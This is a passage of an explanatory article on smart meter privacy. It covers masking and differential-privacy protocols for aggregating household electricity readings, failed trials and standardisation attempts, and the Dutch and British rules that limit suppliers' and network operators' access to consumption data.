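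The protocol also still required trust in the operator, who could invent meters or send the real ones a software update that switched the masking off. A neutral body could register every meter, and a certified update function could alert customers to new software, but Defend and Kursawe thought the industry was unlikely to introduce these safeguards. They assumed that operators were largely honest but might be tempted if they already held a large collection of readings. On that assumption, masking is still useful because it prevents operators from building up such a collection.

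### Persuading the industry

Defend and Kursawe spent much more time on marketing than on the tests. One difficulty was that newspapers had recently reported on Craig Gentry's fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data but at the time required gigabytes of keys. People in the industry who had heard of it assumed the much simpler masking protocol would be just as impractical. The researchers' first breakthrough came when they explained the protocol with Lego bricks, and their second when they could point to uses for which it was better than any alternative.

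Committees that write technical standards were another difficult audience. According to Defend and Kursawe, they dislike patented technology, although it often ends up in standards anyway. They also dislike long lists of options, which make it harder for products from different manufacturers to work together, and they dislike researchers who keep returning with a slightly better protocol. Defend and Kursawe therefore argued for settling on a workable protocol, because a perfect one would exist only on paper in ten years, when hundreds of millions of meters would be in homes without any such protection.

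In the 2015 talk, Defend recommended interviewing future users before choosing a protocol and asking, for example, what information they would want if a "privacy fairy" removed every restriction. The answers usually showed that they needed only a result calculated from private data. Defend also advised presenting privacy as a benefit to the business, because a company could legally obtain data otherwise out of reach and would have no private readings to protect or lose. Dutch operators had reason to take this advice, since they had lost millions when the Senate blocked two smart meter bills in 2009.

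Two of the other lessons are hard to reconcile. Defend argued that a simple protocol that needs few changes is more likely to be adopted than one with more features, but also that designers should include every property they need from the start, because later changes are difficult. The team followed the first lesson in the test, and Defend acknowledged that they had passed over more robust protocols to make integration easier. As a result, the version offered for standardisation was also the one that handled a missing meter worst.

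### What happened to the field trial and the standard

In 2013, Defend and Kursawe planned to repeat the tests over mobile or power-line connections, possibly run a field trial, and explore adding the protocol to a standard. The timeline in the 2015 slides runs from the protocol's publication in 2011 to "input for standardization" and lists no field trial. No report of one seems to have appeared since.

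The effort to standardise the protocol has left no visible trace in DLMS/COSEM. The security chapter of the DLMS User Association's *DLMS/COSEM Architecture and Protocols* (2025) covers encryption, signatures, key agreement and certificates, but has no heading for masking or private totals. *COSEM Interface Classes* (2025), the association's catalogue of meter functions, has no entry for aggregation groups. The association published a newer edition of the catalogue in February 2026, and its public overview, *Core Specifications*, does not mention private totals either.

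The standard did gain other features during those years. The association added functions for prepayment and data protection in 2014, and in 2025 it added attestation, which lets a meter prove that it is a genuine, approved device. The standard includes Diffie-Hellman key agreement on elliptic curves, but it lacks the messages for forming a group of meters and the rule for turning shared keys into masks. The association lists a patent held by the meter manufacturer Itron on downloading new software to devices, so patents were not an absolute barrier.

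Dutch meters use DLMS/COSEM, but in their 2019 description of the Dutch system, Van Aubel and Poll mention only consent and codes of conduct as protection for readings, not cryptographic totals. By then ENCS, which had run the hundred-meter test, was helping Dutch network operators write security requirements for buying meters and was testing the models they considered. Those operators could have ordered meters with masking built in.

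## Load reports with differential privacy

The masking protocol in the hundred-meter test gives the operator an exact total, so anyone who has that total and knows the other homes' consumption can work out the remaining household's by subtraction. This matters most when the operator shares totals, for instance with companies that want to know where the grid needs batteries, because the operator can't control what the recipients already know. Differential privacy helps only if the noise added to the total is large enough to hide one home's consumption but small enough to leave the neighbourhood's load recognisable.

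### Noise for one report

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two sets of readings that are identical except that one of them leaves out a particular household. A procedure $A$ for producing reports is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible reports,

$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D_2) \in S]$$

With an epsilon of 1, one household's data can make a report at most 2.7 times as likely. *DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012) translates epsilon into an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. If the attacker initially considers two possibilities equally likely, such as a family being at home or away, their chance of picking the right one after seeing the report is at most $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. This is 88% for an epsilon of 2, 73% for 1, 62% for 0.5 and 52% for 0.1. The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other household's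 readings, as long as each home's consumption is independent of the others'.

The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that one household can change the result. For a total, this is the largest possible reading. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and sets its scale to

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}$$

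The noise has an average size of $\lambda$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$.

Suppose a household can use at most 5 kWh in a half-hour and epsilon is 1. The scale is then 5 kWh and the standard deviation about 7.1 kWh, however many homes the total covers. If homes use 0.4 kWh on average, the noise compares with the true total as follows:

| Homes | True total | Standard deviation of the noise |
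|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 kWh | 177% of the total |
| 100 | 40 kWh | 18% |
| 1,000 | 400 kWh | 1.8% |

A report on ten homes would be useless and often negative, but a report on a thousand would be good enough for most planning. A home charging a car and heating water might exceed the 5 kWh limit, which corresponds to a steady 10 kW. The meter would have to count such a reading as 5 kWh, so the total would be slightly too low.

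### Noise for many reports

The epsilons of successive reports add up. An operator that publishes 48 half-hourly totals a day, each with an epsilon of 1, guarantees only an epsilon of 48 for the day, which is practically no protection. To keep the day's total at 1, each report can have an epsilon of only 1/48. The noise then has a standard deviation of 339 kWh, or 85% of the total for a thousand homes. The operator would need groups of 48,000 homes to bring the noise back below 2% of the total.

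This calculation allows for a household that uses 5 kWh in every half-hour, or 240 kWh a day. If no home can use more than 50 kWh a day, one home can change the 48 totals by at most 50 kWh altogether, so a scale of 50 kWh is enough. The standard deviation falls to 71 kWh, or 18% of the total for a thousand homes, which is still ten times the noise needed for a single report.

Publishing reports over months or years also weakens privacy. Jelasity and Birman, in *Distributional Differential Privacy for Large-Scale Smart Metering* (2014), point out that a household's stable features, such as its size, habits and appliances, influence every report. By averaging a year of reports for 18:00, an attacker can reduce noise of 7.1 kWh to about 0.37 kWh. A home that regularly uses 2 kWh at that hour would then stand out to somebody who knew the averages of the other homes.

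Jelasity and Birman's remedy is to choose part of the noise once and reuse it in every report. Averaging doesn't remove this constant part, but it also leaves the totals slightly wrong, always in the same direction. They conclude that the extra noise is small. Their method assumes that a home's readings at a given time of day are independent from one day to the next. They checked this on 88 days of data from three homes and found no obvious pattern, which is weak evidence for a national system.

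### How DREAM divides the noise among the meters

Somebody has to add the noise, and a supplier that holds the exact total could simply leave it out. Each meter could add the full amount to its own reading instead, but a thousand separate draws would give the total a standard deviation of 224 kWh, more than half of the 400 kWh consumed. (Acs and Castelluccia write that the error grows in proportion to the number of meters. Independent draws partly cancel, so it actually grows with the square root.)

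In DREAM, each meter adds only a small share, and the shares sum to exactly the Laplace noise that one report needs. The method relies on two facts about probability distributions. A Laplace variable is the difference between two exponential variables, and an exponential variable is the sum of $N$ independent gamma variables with shape $1/N$. Each of the $N$ meters therefore draws two gamma variables, $G_j$ and $G'_j$, with that shape and the scale $\lambda$. It adds the first to its reading $r_j$ and subtracts the second, so that

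$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} (r_j + G_j - G'_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j + \text{Laplace}(\lambda)$$

Most shares are almost zero, and occasionally one is large. A share therefore hardly hides the reading it is added to, so the meters also have to mask their messages. DREAM uses masks that cancel in pairs, much like those of Kursawe and colleagues.

Take the three homes from the masking example, with readings of 3, 5 and 2 and pairwise masks of 17, 42 and 71. Suppose they draw noise shares of 0, 2 and −1. Modulo 100, they send:

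| Meter | Reading | Noise share | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | +17 +42 | 62 |
| 2 | 5 | +2 | −17 +71 | 61 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −42 −71 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0 | 211, or 11 |

The supplier learns that the homes used about 11 units. It never has the exact total of 10, so it can't publish or share that figure.

In a large group, each meter shares masks with only some of the others and picks new partners at random for every interval. To unmask a meter's reading, the supplier would have to control all of that meter's partners. Acs and Castelluccia consider a group of 100 meters in which the supplier controls half and each meter has about 30 partners. At one reading every five minutes, the supplier would unmask a reading from a given household about once every 458 years.

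### Missing and invented meters

When a meter fails to report in DREAM, its masks don't cancel. Its share of the noise is also missing, which makes the total less private than it should be. Acs and Castelluccia compensate for the missing noise by making every share larger. To tolerate $M$ failures, the meters draw shares as if only $N - M$ of them existed. When every meter reports, the total therefore contains more noise than necessary. By their formula, preparing for half the meters to fail makes the average error 50% larger when none do.

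The meters need a second round of messages to remove the leftover masks. Each meter adds another secret number to its first message. Suppose meter 1 adds 20 and sends 82, meter 2 adds 35 and sends 96, and meter 3 fails. The supplier announces that meter 3 is missing. The other two meters each reply with their secret number plus the mask they shared with meter 3, so meter 1 sends 62 and meter 2 sends 106, which is 6 modulo 100. The supplier subtracts both replies from the sum of the first messages and gets 110, which is 10 modulo 100. This is the total of 8 plus the two noise shares.

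The supplier could also subtract meter 1's reply from meter 1's message alone. That gives 20, the reading of 3 plus the mask of 17 shared with meter 2, so the reading stays hidden. A late message from meter 3 would reveal nothing either, because meter 3's secret number still hides the contents. The protocol's weakness is that it always needs the second round, even if every meter reported. If a meter fails between the rounds, the supplier can't remove that meter's secret number from the total, which is then useless. Acs and Castelluccia consider such a failure very unlikely, but operators whose meters communicate over noisy power lines would probably disagree.

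Fake meters are more dangerous in DREAM than in a scheme where a trusted party adds all the noise, because they don't contribute their share of the noise. If the maximum number of fakes is known, the real meters can compensate for them as they do for failed meters. A supplier could also exaggerate the size of the group so that each meter adds too little noise. Acs and Castelluccia suggest fixing the group size, for example at 100, or giving every meter a list of the group's members with their certificates.

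### Errors and appliances in the simulation

Acs and Castelluccia had no suitable measurements from real homes, so they simulated 3,000 households with one to five residents on a working day in November. The simulator switched 33 kinds of appliance on and off according to published statistics. With ten-minute readings, an epsilon of 1 for each reading and groups of 100 homes, the average error was 13% of the total. This is close to the 12.5% in the example above, where noise with an average size of 5 kWh is added to the 40 kWh that 100 homes use.

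Grouping homes with similar daily consumption reduced the error to 7%, because the largest reading in such a group is closer to the average. Households would have to disclose their average daily consumption, but the supplier can work that out from their bills.

These results are somewhat optimistic. The simulation sets the noise in each interval according to the largest reading in the group, and assumes the meters know that reading beforehand. Real meters would need a fixed limit high enough for any interval, so they would add more noise when usage is low.

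The simulation also measured how well the noise hides individual appliances over a day. These are the average epsilons for a group of 100, with the corresponding limit on an attacker's chance of guessing whether the household used the appliance, starting from even odds:

| Appliance | Epsilon over 24 hours | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 0.50 | 62% |
| Personal computer | 1.42 | 81% |
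| Washing machine | 3.07 | 96% |
| Lighting | 4.89 | 99% |
| Storage heaters | 30.45 | almost 100% |

The percentages are upper limits for an attacker who knows everything else about the group, so a real attacker would usually do worse. In a separate test, Acs and Castelluccia gave the attacker the noisy consumption of a single appliance and asked when the household had switched it on. For televisions, the best attack was wrong by 2.5 hours on average, against 5.4 hours for random guessing. They concluded that noise can hide what people are doing at home, but that hiding whether anybody is there may be hard. Increasing the group from 100 homes to 200 strengthens privacy, because the supplier can double the noise, and so halve epsilon, at about the same percentage error.

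### Noisy bills and later rebates

In the scheme by Danezis and colleagues, the customer adds a random, non-negative amount of noise to the bill, so the supplier always receives at least what it is owed. The average extra payment equals the sensitivity divided by epsilon, where the sensitivity is the most the customer could have spent in the period being hidden.

Their intelligence agency, with 10,000 leased processors at $0.12 an hour each, can spend at most $1,200 in an hour or $28,800 in a day. Its average extra cost per year would be:

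| Period to hide | Epsilon 0.1, yearly bill | Epsilon 0.1, monthly bills | Epsilon 0.01, yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one hour | $12,000 | $144,000 | $120,000 |
| Any one day | $288,000 | $3,456,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Any one week | $2,016,000 | more than the maximum bill | more than the maximum bill |

Running every processor all year would cost $10,512,000. If adding noise would cost more than that, the agency might as well always pay the maximum, which hides everything. Monthly billing makes the noise twelve times as expensive because every bill needs its own.

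The same calculation applies to a household. If it could use up to 50 kWh in a day at 30 cents per kWh, hiding one day's use with an epsilon of 0.1 would add an average of $150 to each bill, which few people would pay for privacy.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the noise can only increase the bill. Suppose an adversary knows that the agency's other days cost $5 million and sees a bill for $5,010,000. The remaining day cost at most $10,000, so it can't have been a day of full use, which costs $28,800. With an epsilon of 0.1, the noise is small enough to rule out a day of full use about 10% of the time. Danezis and colleagues accept this because they assume customers mind less if others learn that their consumption was low than that it was high.

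Customers can reclaim the extra payments later, which makes the scheme affordable. The supplier stores a commitment to the customer's balance, the sum of all the noise so far, without knowing its value. For example, a customer who owes 180 in the first month and adds 40 pays 220, which leaves a hidden balance of 40. If the customer owes 150 in the second month and subtracts 25, they pay 125 and the balance falls to 15. With each payment, the customer sends a commitment to that month's noise and a zero-knowledge proof that the new balance isn't negative. The supplier combines the new commitment with the stored one. It can't tell whether a payment contains extra money or a rebate. An initial deposit would let the customer subtract noise from the first bill.

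The lasting cost is that the customer can't use or invest the money in the meantime. A customer who closes the account and withdraws the whole balance would also reveal the exact total for all the years, but not how it was spread over the months.

### Batteries that change the real load

*Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging* (Backes and Meiser, 2012) adds noise to the load a home draws. A rechargeable battery in the home charges or discharges by random amounts, so the meter correctly records a load that no longer matches what the residents are doing. The household doesn't have to trust the meter or the supplier. The battery also protects against someone tapping the power line, an attack that Acs and Castelluccia explicitly exclude.

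The battery has to supply or absorb all the noise, which limits what it can hide. To conceal any change of up to 5 kWh in a half-hour with an epsilon of 1, it would have to charge or discharge by an average of 5 kWh every half-hour, which takes 10 kW. The random amounts also accumulate, and after a day (48 half-hours) their sum has a standard deviation of 49 kWh, several times the capacity of an ordinary home battery. A television that uses 0.1 kWh in a half-hour is much easier to hide. The standard deviation after a day is then about 1 kWh, which a home battery can handle.

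Bills and neighbourhood totals remain exact, because the battery adds noise by changing how much electricity the home actually draws, and the meter records that draw accurately. The household pays for the battery, its wear and the energy lost in charging. If many homes did this, the network operator would also have to handle the random swings in load.

### Who adds the noise in practice

In DREAM, the meters add noise before the supplier receives anything. Most organisations that use differential privacy instead collect the raw data and add noise to what they release. This protects people from whoever receives the statistics, but not from the organisation or from anyone who breaks into its database.

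*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted, records whether each deployment adds noise on users' devices or relies on a central holder of raw data. Apple adds noise on customers' phones and computers, and Microsoft on Windows machines, but most of the other entries are central. The only electricity project among the entries with published privacy parameters is also central. Recurve, a company that analyses energy data for utilities, helped OhmConnect share data from its virtual power plant, a large group of customers who cut their consumption when the grid needs it.

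The project's technical paper reports an epsilon of 0.843, but Ted recalculated it as 4.72. The project used a random sample of about 12% of the customers, which improves privacy because any one person is probably not in it, but the paper used the wrong formula for this effect. The correction raises the limit on an attacker's chance of a correct guess from 70% to 99%. If the project's sampling method doesn't qualify for this improvement at all, epsilon is 6.8. Most readers of such a report would be unable to notice the mistake. NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a public register of deployments in *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), which might help experts find similar errors.

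Recurve has also used noise in its work for utilities. Its *Real World Use-Cases for Energy Differential Privacy* (2021) reports that the company published noisy load curves to show how the pandemic had changed energy use. It also describes how a utility could give contractors a list of heavy users without exposing anybody. For each building, a computer flips two coins. If the first shows heads, the computer answers truthfully whether the building is in the top half for consumption. If the first shows tails, the second coin decides the answer. Three quarters of the buildings on the resulting list are heavy users, and a quarter of the heavy users are missing from it. The epsilon is about 1.1. Recurve sells these services, so its enthusiasm deserves some skepticism, but the method is sound and dates from surveys in the 1960s.

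California came close to using differential privacy much earlier. *Practicing differential privacy* (2015), by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes how he and Cynthia Dwork, one of the technique's inventors, proposed it to the state's utilities regulator, which was deciding who could access smart meter data. The first reactions were very positive, but a group of researchers used to working with raw readings feared that noise would hinder their work. Hardt's side removed the researchers' project from its proposal, but the researchers kept lobbying and filed a critical comment too late for anyone to answer. The judge's proposed decision in 2014 didn't recommend differential privacy for any purpose. A consumer group that needed only simple totals, which noise would have protected easily, ended up with almost no data.

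The regulator's decision that year instead allowed the release of monthly averages by postal code if they covered at least 15 meters and no meter accounted for more than 15% of the consumption, according to Recurve's *What is differential privacy?*. The decision set no such rule for hourly or 15-minute data. This kind of rule doesn't prevent someone from finding one home's consumption by subtraction, because a total for 16 homes and a total for 15 of them can both satisfy it.

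*Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (Westrich, 2025) proposes a system for California. State rules let utilities use readings freely for billing and running the grid, but most other uses require either the customer's consent or data that nobody could reasonably trace to a customer. Under the proposal, the utility would keep the raw readings in an encrypted store. Outside analysts would send queries to a central gateway, which would add noise to the answers and keep a ledger of how much epsilon the analysts had used.

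Westrich states that with an epsilon of 1 or less, the noise is below 1% of a feeder's hourly total. This is plausible for a single report with an epsilon of exactly 1. If a home can use up to 10 kWh in an hour and averages 0.8 kWh, the noise averages 10 kWh in size, so the feeder would need at least 1,250 homes to keep it within 1%. At an epsilon of 0.1, it would need 12,500. Publishing a total every hour would also use 24 times as much epsilon per day as publishing one report. The utility could use the ledger to see when to stop answering queries, but staff whose jobs gave them access could still look up any household's readings.

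## Legal limits on access to readings in the Netherlands and Britain

Adding noise to published reports does not protect the raw readings in a utility's database, but a law can limit which readings the company collects and how it uses them. The Netherlands and Britain both relied mainly on such rules, and neither required a device like the German gateway to keep detailed readings in the home.

### The Dutch Senate and compulsory meters

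In January 2008, the Dutch government introduced the first of two smart metering bills, partly to carry out an EU directive on energy efficiency. According to *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012), the bills required every household to have a meter that sent the network operator quarter-hourly readings for electricity and hourly readings for gas. The operator could also switch off the supply remotely. Refusing the meter would be an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

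The Dutch Data Protection Authority objected that the government had provided no legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and had not made clear which companies would see which readings. The minister then changed the plan so that the network operator would need a household's explicit consent before passing its hourly or quarter-hourly readings to the supplier. The network operator would still collect all the readings and send daily ones to the supplier without consent. The Authority accepted this, and the lower house passed both bills in July 2008.

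The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied and commissioned a study from Cuijpers and Koops of Tilburg University. The Authority had checked the bills only against the Dutch Data Protection Act, but their study tested them against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also protects the home and family life. Under Article 8, a government may interfere with privacy only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of several listed aims, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, a measure must meet a pressing social need and go no further than its purpose requires. Its benefits must also be proportionate to the harm, and there must be no less intrusive alternative.

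Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the government had not shown that it was necessary to send hourly and quarter-hourly readings to network operators, to send daily readings to operators and suppliers, or to force every household to take a meter. The main aim was to save energy, and a display inside the home might achieve that just as well as a supplier's website, without any reading leaving the house. A more efficient industry was a real benefit but, in their view, not a pressing social need. They also thought that statistical or anonymised data might serve some of the government's aims. They did not prove that these alternatives would work equally well, but under Article 8 the government had to justify the intrusion, and it had not studied the alternatives properly.

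The Senate took up these objections in the spring of 2009. The compulsory rollout and the prison sentence alarmed senators most, and on 7 April they refused to accept the bills unless the minister changed them. The Dutch Senate can't amend a bill, but it can threaten to reject one unless the minister promises a second bill to correct it.

Cuijpers and Koops were writing about the influence of their own study, so their account calls for some caution. A document on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, cites the study among the new facts that senators had to consider. But it also describes the expected energy saving of 2% as uncertain and mentions a survey in which the public did not support the bill. Privacy was therefore an important objection, but the bill had other weaknesses too.

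### What the revised Dutch law allowed

Parliament completed the revised legislation in February 2011. Households now had four choices:

- keep the old meter
- have a smart meter but ask the network operator to stop reading it
- have a smart meter with a standard set of readings
- agree to more detailed readings

Under the standard arrangement, the network operator could read the meter once a year for the annual bill, every two months for a summary of consumption, and whenever the household moved or changed supplier. This meant about seven scheduled readings a year, compared with the 35,040 the operator would have received under the original legislative bills. More frequent readings required the household's unambiguous consent, which it could withdraw at any time without penalty. The operator could pass on to the supplier only what the supplier needed for its legal tasks.

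This protects even people who never think about their meter data, because nobody can steal or misuse a reading that no company has collected. However, seven readings a year are too few to bill a tariff with hourly prices. A household that wants such a tariff has to give up this protection and trust the companies with its load profile, although a private billing protocol could calculate the same bill without revealing the profile.

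The standard arrangement also had an open-ended exception that let the network operator collect whatever data it needed for technical management and its other legal duties, including checking that meters worked properly. A household that had its meter switched off "administratively" also had to rely on the operator not to read it, because the meter stayed on the wall.

In *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, a comment published by Privacy First, Jaap-Henk Hoepman questioned whether the revision improved privacy and argued that households should have to opt in. He later designed one of the protocols that tolerate meter failures. Cuijpers and Koops were more positive, since the most detailed readings now required consent, but they warned that the right to refuse might not last. EU law called for 80% of consumers to have smart meters by 2020 if an economic assessment was favourable, and the government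 might pressure people if too many refused.

The Dutch government decided in 2014 to offer the meters nationwide, and nearly 3 million households had one by the end of 2016. A new Energy Act replaced the old electricity and gas laws on 1 January 2026, so the four choices from 2011 may no longer match a household's rights.

### Three levels of detail in Britain

British smart meters store at least thirteen months of half-hourly readings, and the Data and Communications Company (DCC) gives authorised companies remote access to them. The government therefore had to decide how much of this record each company could fetch. It consulted on a set of rules in April 2012 and confirmed most of them that December, in the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Smart Metering Implementation Programme* (2012). For suppliers, the rules depend on the period that each figure covers:

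| Period covered | Figures per year | When the supplier may have them |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | Without consent, for billing and other legal duties |
| One day | 365 | For any purpose except marketing, unless the customer objects |
| Half an hour | 17,520 | Only with the customer's explicit consent |

The period each reading covers is separate from how often the supplier contacts the meter, so a supplier with the customer's consent could collect 48 half-hourly figures once a day. Using any of the data for marketing requires explicit consent, because the government's research found that people worried most about unwanted sales approaches.

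A supplier can obtain daily data without consent if it has reasonable grounds to suspect theft, needs an accurate bill when a customer moves out, or has to answer a customer's query. It can use half-hourly data in an approved trial unless the customer objects.

The government described the result as a workable balance between privacy, competition and the benefits of the data. Several suppliers had wanted half-hourly data by default, mainly for time-of-use tariffs and settlement. Consumer and privacy groups, and the energy regulator Ofgem, were concerned about making even daily data available by default, because suppliers might use it, for example, to pressure customers with low incomes or to gain an unfair advantage over other companies offering energy advice. The government kept the daily rule but promised to review it within three years.

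The default mattered because few people change it. Suppliers cited schemes in other sectors and countries where typically 0–5% of people took part if they had to opt in, but up to about 90% if they had to opt out, according to the April consultation, also part of the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Smart Metering Implementation Programme* (2012). These rates are weak evidence of what people want. In one supplier's survey, only 6% of customers with smart meters said they would object to half-hourly collection, but 71% of people in a survey for the consumer group Which? preferred suppliers to collect data weekly or less often.

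The Austrian study by Radovanovic and colleagues gives some support to the government's dividing line, because guesses about households became less accurate mainly when readings went from hourly to daily.

### Who checks that the customer agreed

The British government put the rules for suppliers into their operating licences, which Ofgem can enforce, because it considered a voluntary code too weak. The licence conditions took effect in June 2013. General data protection law continued to apply, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, supported having specific rules for energy.

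The communications system does not itself enforce a customer's choice. The Department of Energy and Climate Change explained in April 2012 that the DCC would check that a company was the meter's registered supplier, but not that the customer had consented to the request. By requesting the data, the supplier would confirm that it had permission. A supplier that requested half-hourly readings without consent would therefore receive them, and someone would have to discover the breach afterwards.

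Suppliers must keep records of consent, and the Department of Energy and Climate Change wanted auditors to be able to check suppliers' requests to the DCC. Other companies that use the DCC, such as price comparison sites, face stricter conditions. They need consent for any consumption data and must undergo privacy assessments. These checks can deter misuse and provide evidence for a penalty, but they can't undo the disclosure of readings a supplier has already seen.

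Some of the protection for households depends on steps they may not know to take. When people move out, their supplier can flag the meter so that the next residents can't see the old readings, but only if someone tells the supplier about the move. The government also relaxed two of its proposed safeguards after companies objected. It shortened the notice before daily collection from 14 days to seven and replaced compulsory annual reminders with reminders at "appropriate" intervals.

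### Totals for network operators

Network operators can obtain half-hourly readings without consent for planning and running their networks. They must aggregate or otherwise treat the data so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, nobody can link them to a particular home. An operator first needs approval for a plan that explains which data it will collect, who will process them, how long it will keep them and what benefits it expects. The government handled applications submitted up to the end of 2014, and Ofgem took over after that.

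The plan also had to show that the operator had considered the "best available techniques" for protecting the data. This allowed cryptography but did not require it. The published criteria set no minimum number of homes that a total had to cover.

In April 2012, the Department of Energy and Climate Change acknowledged the main weakness of this approach: somebody might have to collect and temporarily store individual readings before adding them up. It wrote that privacy-enhancing technologies might solve the problem but were "not currently sufficiently developed". Companies responding to an earlier call for evidence had named several candidates, including homomorphic encryption and local data processing. Respondents generally thought that nobody had proven any of them on a commercial scale in the British market. Suppliers advised against making a particular method compulsory before further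 study of the costs and benefits.

That was a fair description of the market in 2012. Elster had built a prototype that masked readings, but Defend and Kursawe did not report their laboratory test on one hundred meters until the following year. However, the lack of commercial experience was as much a reason to arrange a large trial as to wait, and the government had several years before most homes would receive their meters.

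The government also had to consider who should add up the readings. Some suppliers and technology companies proposed the DCC, which they thought might be the cheapest option. Other suppliers and technology companies objected that processing everyone's data in one place would increase people's existing privacy concerns. The Department of Energy and Climate Change did not settle the matter in December and left each network operator to explain its arrangements in its plan.

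With pairwise masks, the network operator in the earlier three-home example receives 62, 59 and 89, from which it can calculate only the total of 10. Under the British rules, the operator or its contractor can receive the actual readings of 3, 5 and 2, add them up, and then delete them. Anyone who later sees only the total learns the same in both cases, but under the British rules an employee or a hacker could see the individual readings before they are deleted.

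Using a trusted company has practical advantages. If the third meter fails, the company can still add the other two readings, 3 and 5, whereas with masking the leftover masks would make the total useless. It can also correct a faulty reading or form a new group of homes without giving any meter new keys. However, households must trust the company to delete the readings when it has promised to, because they cannot check this themselves.

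One supplier asked for access to aggregated half-hourly data on the same terms as network operators. The government refused because it had designed the arrangement for a specific need of the networks, and it was unclear whether suppliers needed data at this level. Yet suppliers had at least one plausible use for totals, since most respondents to the call for evidence had proposed that suppliers use aggregated and anonymised data when buying electricity in advance. The government encouraged suppliers to aggregate or anonymise readings where they didn't need personal data.

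The rules cover only consumption data. Companies can also obtain technical data, such as voltage, from individual homes, but ordinary data protection law applies if that data counts as personal.

### The review of 2018

The government postponed the promised review because the rollout was delayed. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy published it in November 2018 as *Smart Metering Implementation Programme*. By then, more than 12 million smart and advanced meters were operating in British homes and businesses. The department found no clear evidence that the government should relax the rules, and warned that even appearing to weaken them could undermine confidence in smart meters.

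Most of its evidence on households came from surveys. Only 5% of people in one survey and 2% in another raised privacy as a concern. In a third, for the advice charity Citizens Advice, about a quarter were concerned about how suppliers used their data, but 60% of those felt reassured when they heard the rules. The lower figures partly reflect how the questions were asked. The 2% figure came from an open question about any concerns about having a smart meter, and people who don't know what a load profile reveals are unlikely to mention privacy.

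One study found that 94% of customers who remembered a request for their half-hourly data had agreed to it, but only a third of respondents remembered such a request. About ten weeks after installation, only 16% recalled receiving information about how their supplier stored the data. Some suppliers hid the choices in long terms and conditions. Such consent gives a supplier legal permission, but it is weak evidence that the customer understood what they were sharing.

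Progress on totals had been slow. By October 2018, only one electricity network operator, Western Power Distribution, had submitted a plan for detailed consumption data, which Ofgem had approved. Several others complained that anonymising the data could prevent them from realising all the benefits of smart meters. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy replied that they had not provided enough evidence to assess this claim, although one operator submitted more towards the end of the review. The department said it would have to weigh any extra benefit against the greater intrusion on privacy.

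### Half-hourly settlement

Settlement led to the largest change in the British rules. In 2011, most respondents to the call for evidence agreed that suppliers did not yet need half-hourly readings from individual homes for settlement. The government wrote its rules in 2012 so that it could revise them if settlement changed.

Ofgem later proposed to settle the whole market on half-hourly data, so that each supplier would pay according to when its customers used electricity. This would give suppliers a reason to offer cheaper electricity at times of low demand. But if suppliers needed explicit consent to use half-hourly readings, they would have them for only some of their customers.

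Between July and September 2018, Ofgem consulted on letting suppliers access the readings for this purpose. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy cites consumer research for Ofgem in which people ranked half-hourly electricity data as the least sensitive of nine kinds of personal data, which included location and web browsing history. When the researchers described uses that would make the market work better, 55% of people were willing to share their data for all of them and 13% for none. These results support a rule that lets people refuse, because most people accepted sharing but a minority objected.

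In 2019, Ofgem decided that suppliers could use a household's half-hourly readings for settlement unless the household opts out. It approved the wider settlement reform in 2021. Companies began moving meters to the new system in October 2025 and plan to finish in 2027, so the old and new arrangements are both running in 2026.

The new rule reverses the 2012 default for settlement only. A supplier still needs explicit consent to use the same readings for marketing, so a customer's protection now depends more on how the supplier uses the readings than on whether it has them. Customers can't see whether a marketing department has looked at readings that the supplier obtained for settlement. Settlement needs only the total consumption of each supplier's customers in each region and half-hour. Mustafa and colleagues designed their three-server protocol to calculate these totals without showing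 anyone a household's readings.

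## Why few of the protocols were deployed

Other countries besides Britain also chose individual readings over cryptographic totals. No publication in English or Dutch up to 2026 describes a utility that runs a cryptographic protocol for private bills or private totals across its customers' meters. A utility could be using one without announcing it, but it would have good reason to publicize it. Germany's certified gateways keep some detailed readings in the home, but they produce no cryptographic proof that a bill is correct.

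### Trials since the hundred-meter test

The Dutch network operator Stedin tested private aggregation of meter data with the electronics company Technolution and the cryptography company Roseman Labs. Technolution's *Multi-Party Computation protects privacy-sensitive capacity data* describes a proof of concept with six meters. A small computer plugged into each meter's customer port sent protected data to a concentrator, and only the total appeared on a dashboard in Stedin's laboratory. Computable's *Stedin scoort met privacy bij slimme meter data* (2021), an award nomination, called this use of multi-party computation new.

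The trial tested privacy better than it tested integrity. Van Aubel and Poll note that the customer port does not authenticate its data and is easy to imitate, so a household could have sent false readings. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the Netherlands has about 8 million smart meters, but no report of a larger Stedin trial seems to exist.

Alliander, which paid for the hundred-meter test, has made little visible progress either. *Increasing Smart Meter-Based Observability on Low-Voltage Grids* (Busscher, 2024), a master's thesis written at the company, reports that Alliander had not yet tested homomorphic encryption extensively.

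Researchers are still designing new systems. *Homomorphic Encryption for Electrical Metering Aggregation* (2024), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, studies encrypted totals for the tenants of a building. *A Collusion-Resistance Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering Protocol for Operational Utility* (2025) criticises earlier protocols as expensive, hard to deploy and hard to scale, and proposes a new one.

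### Weak meters, slow networks and missing messages

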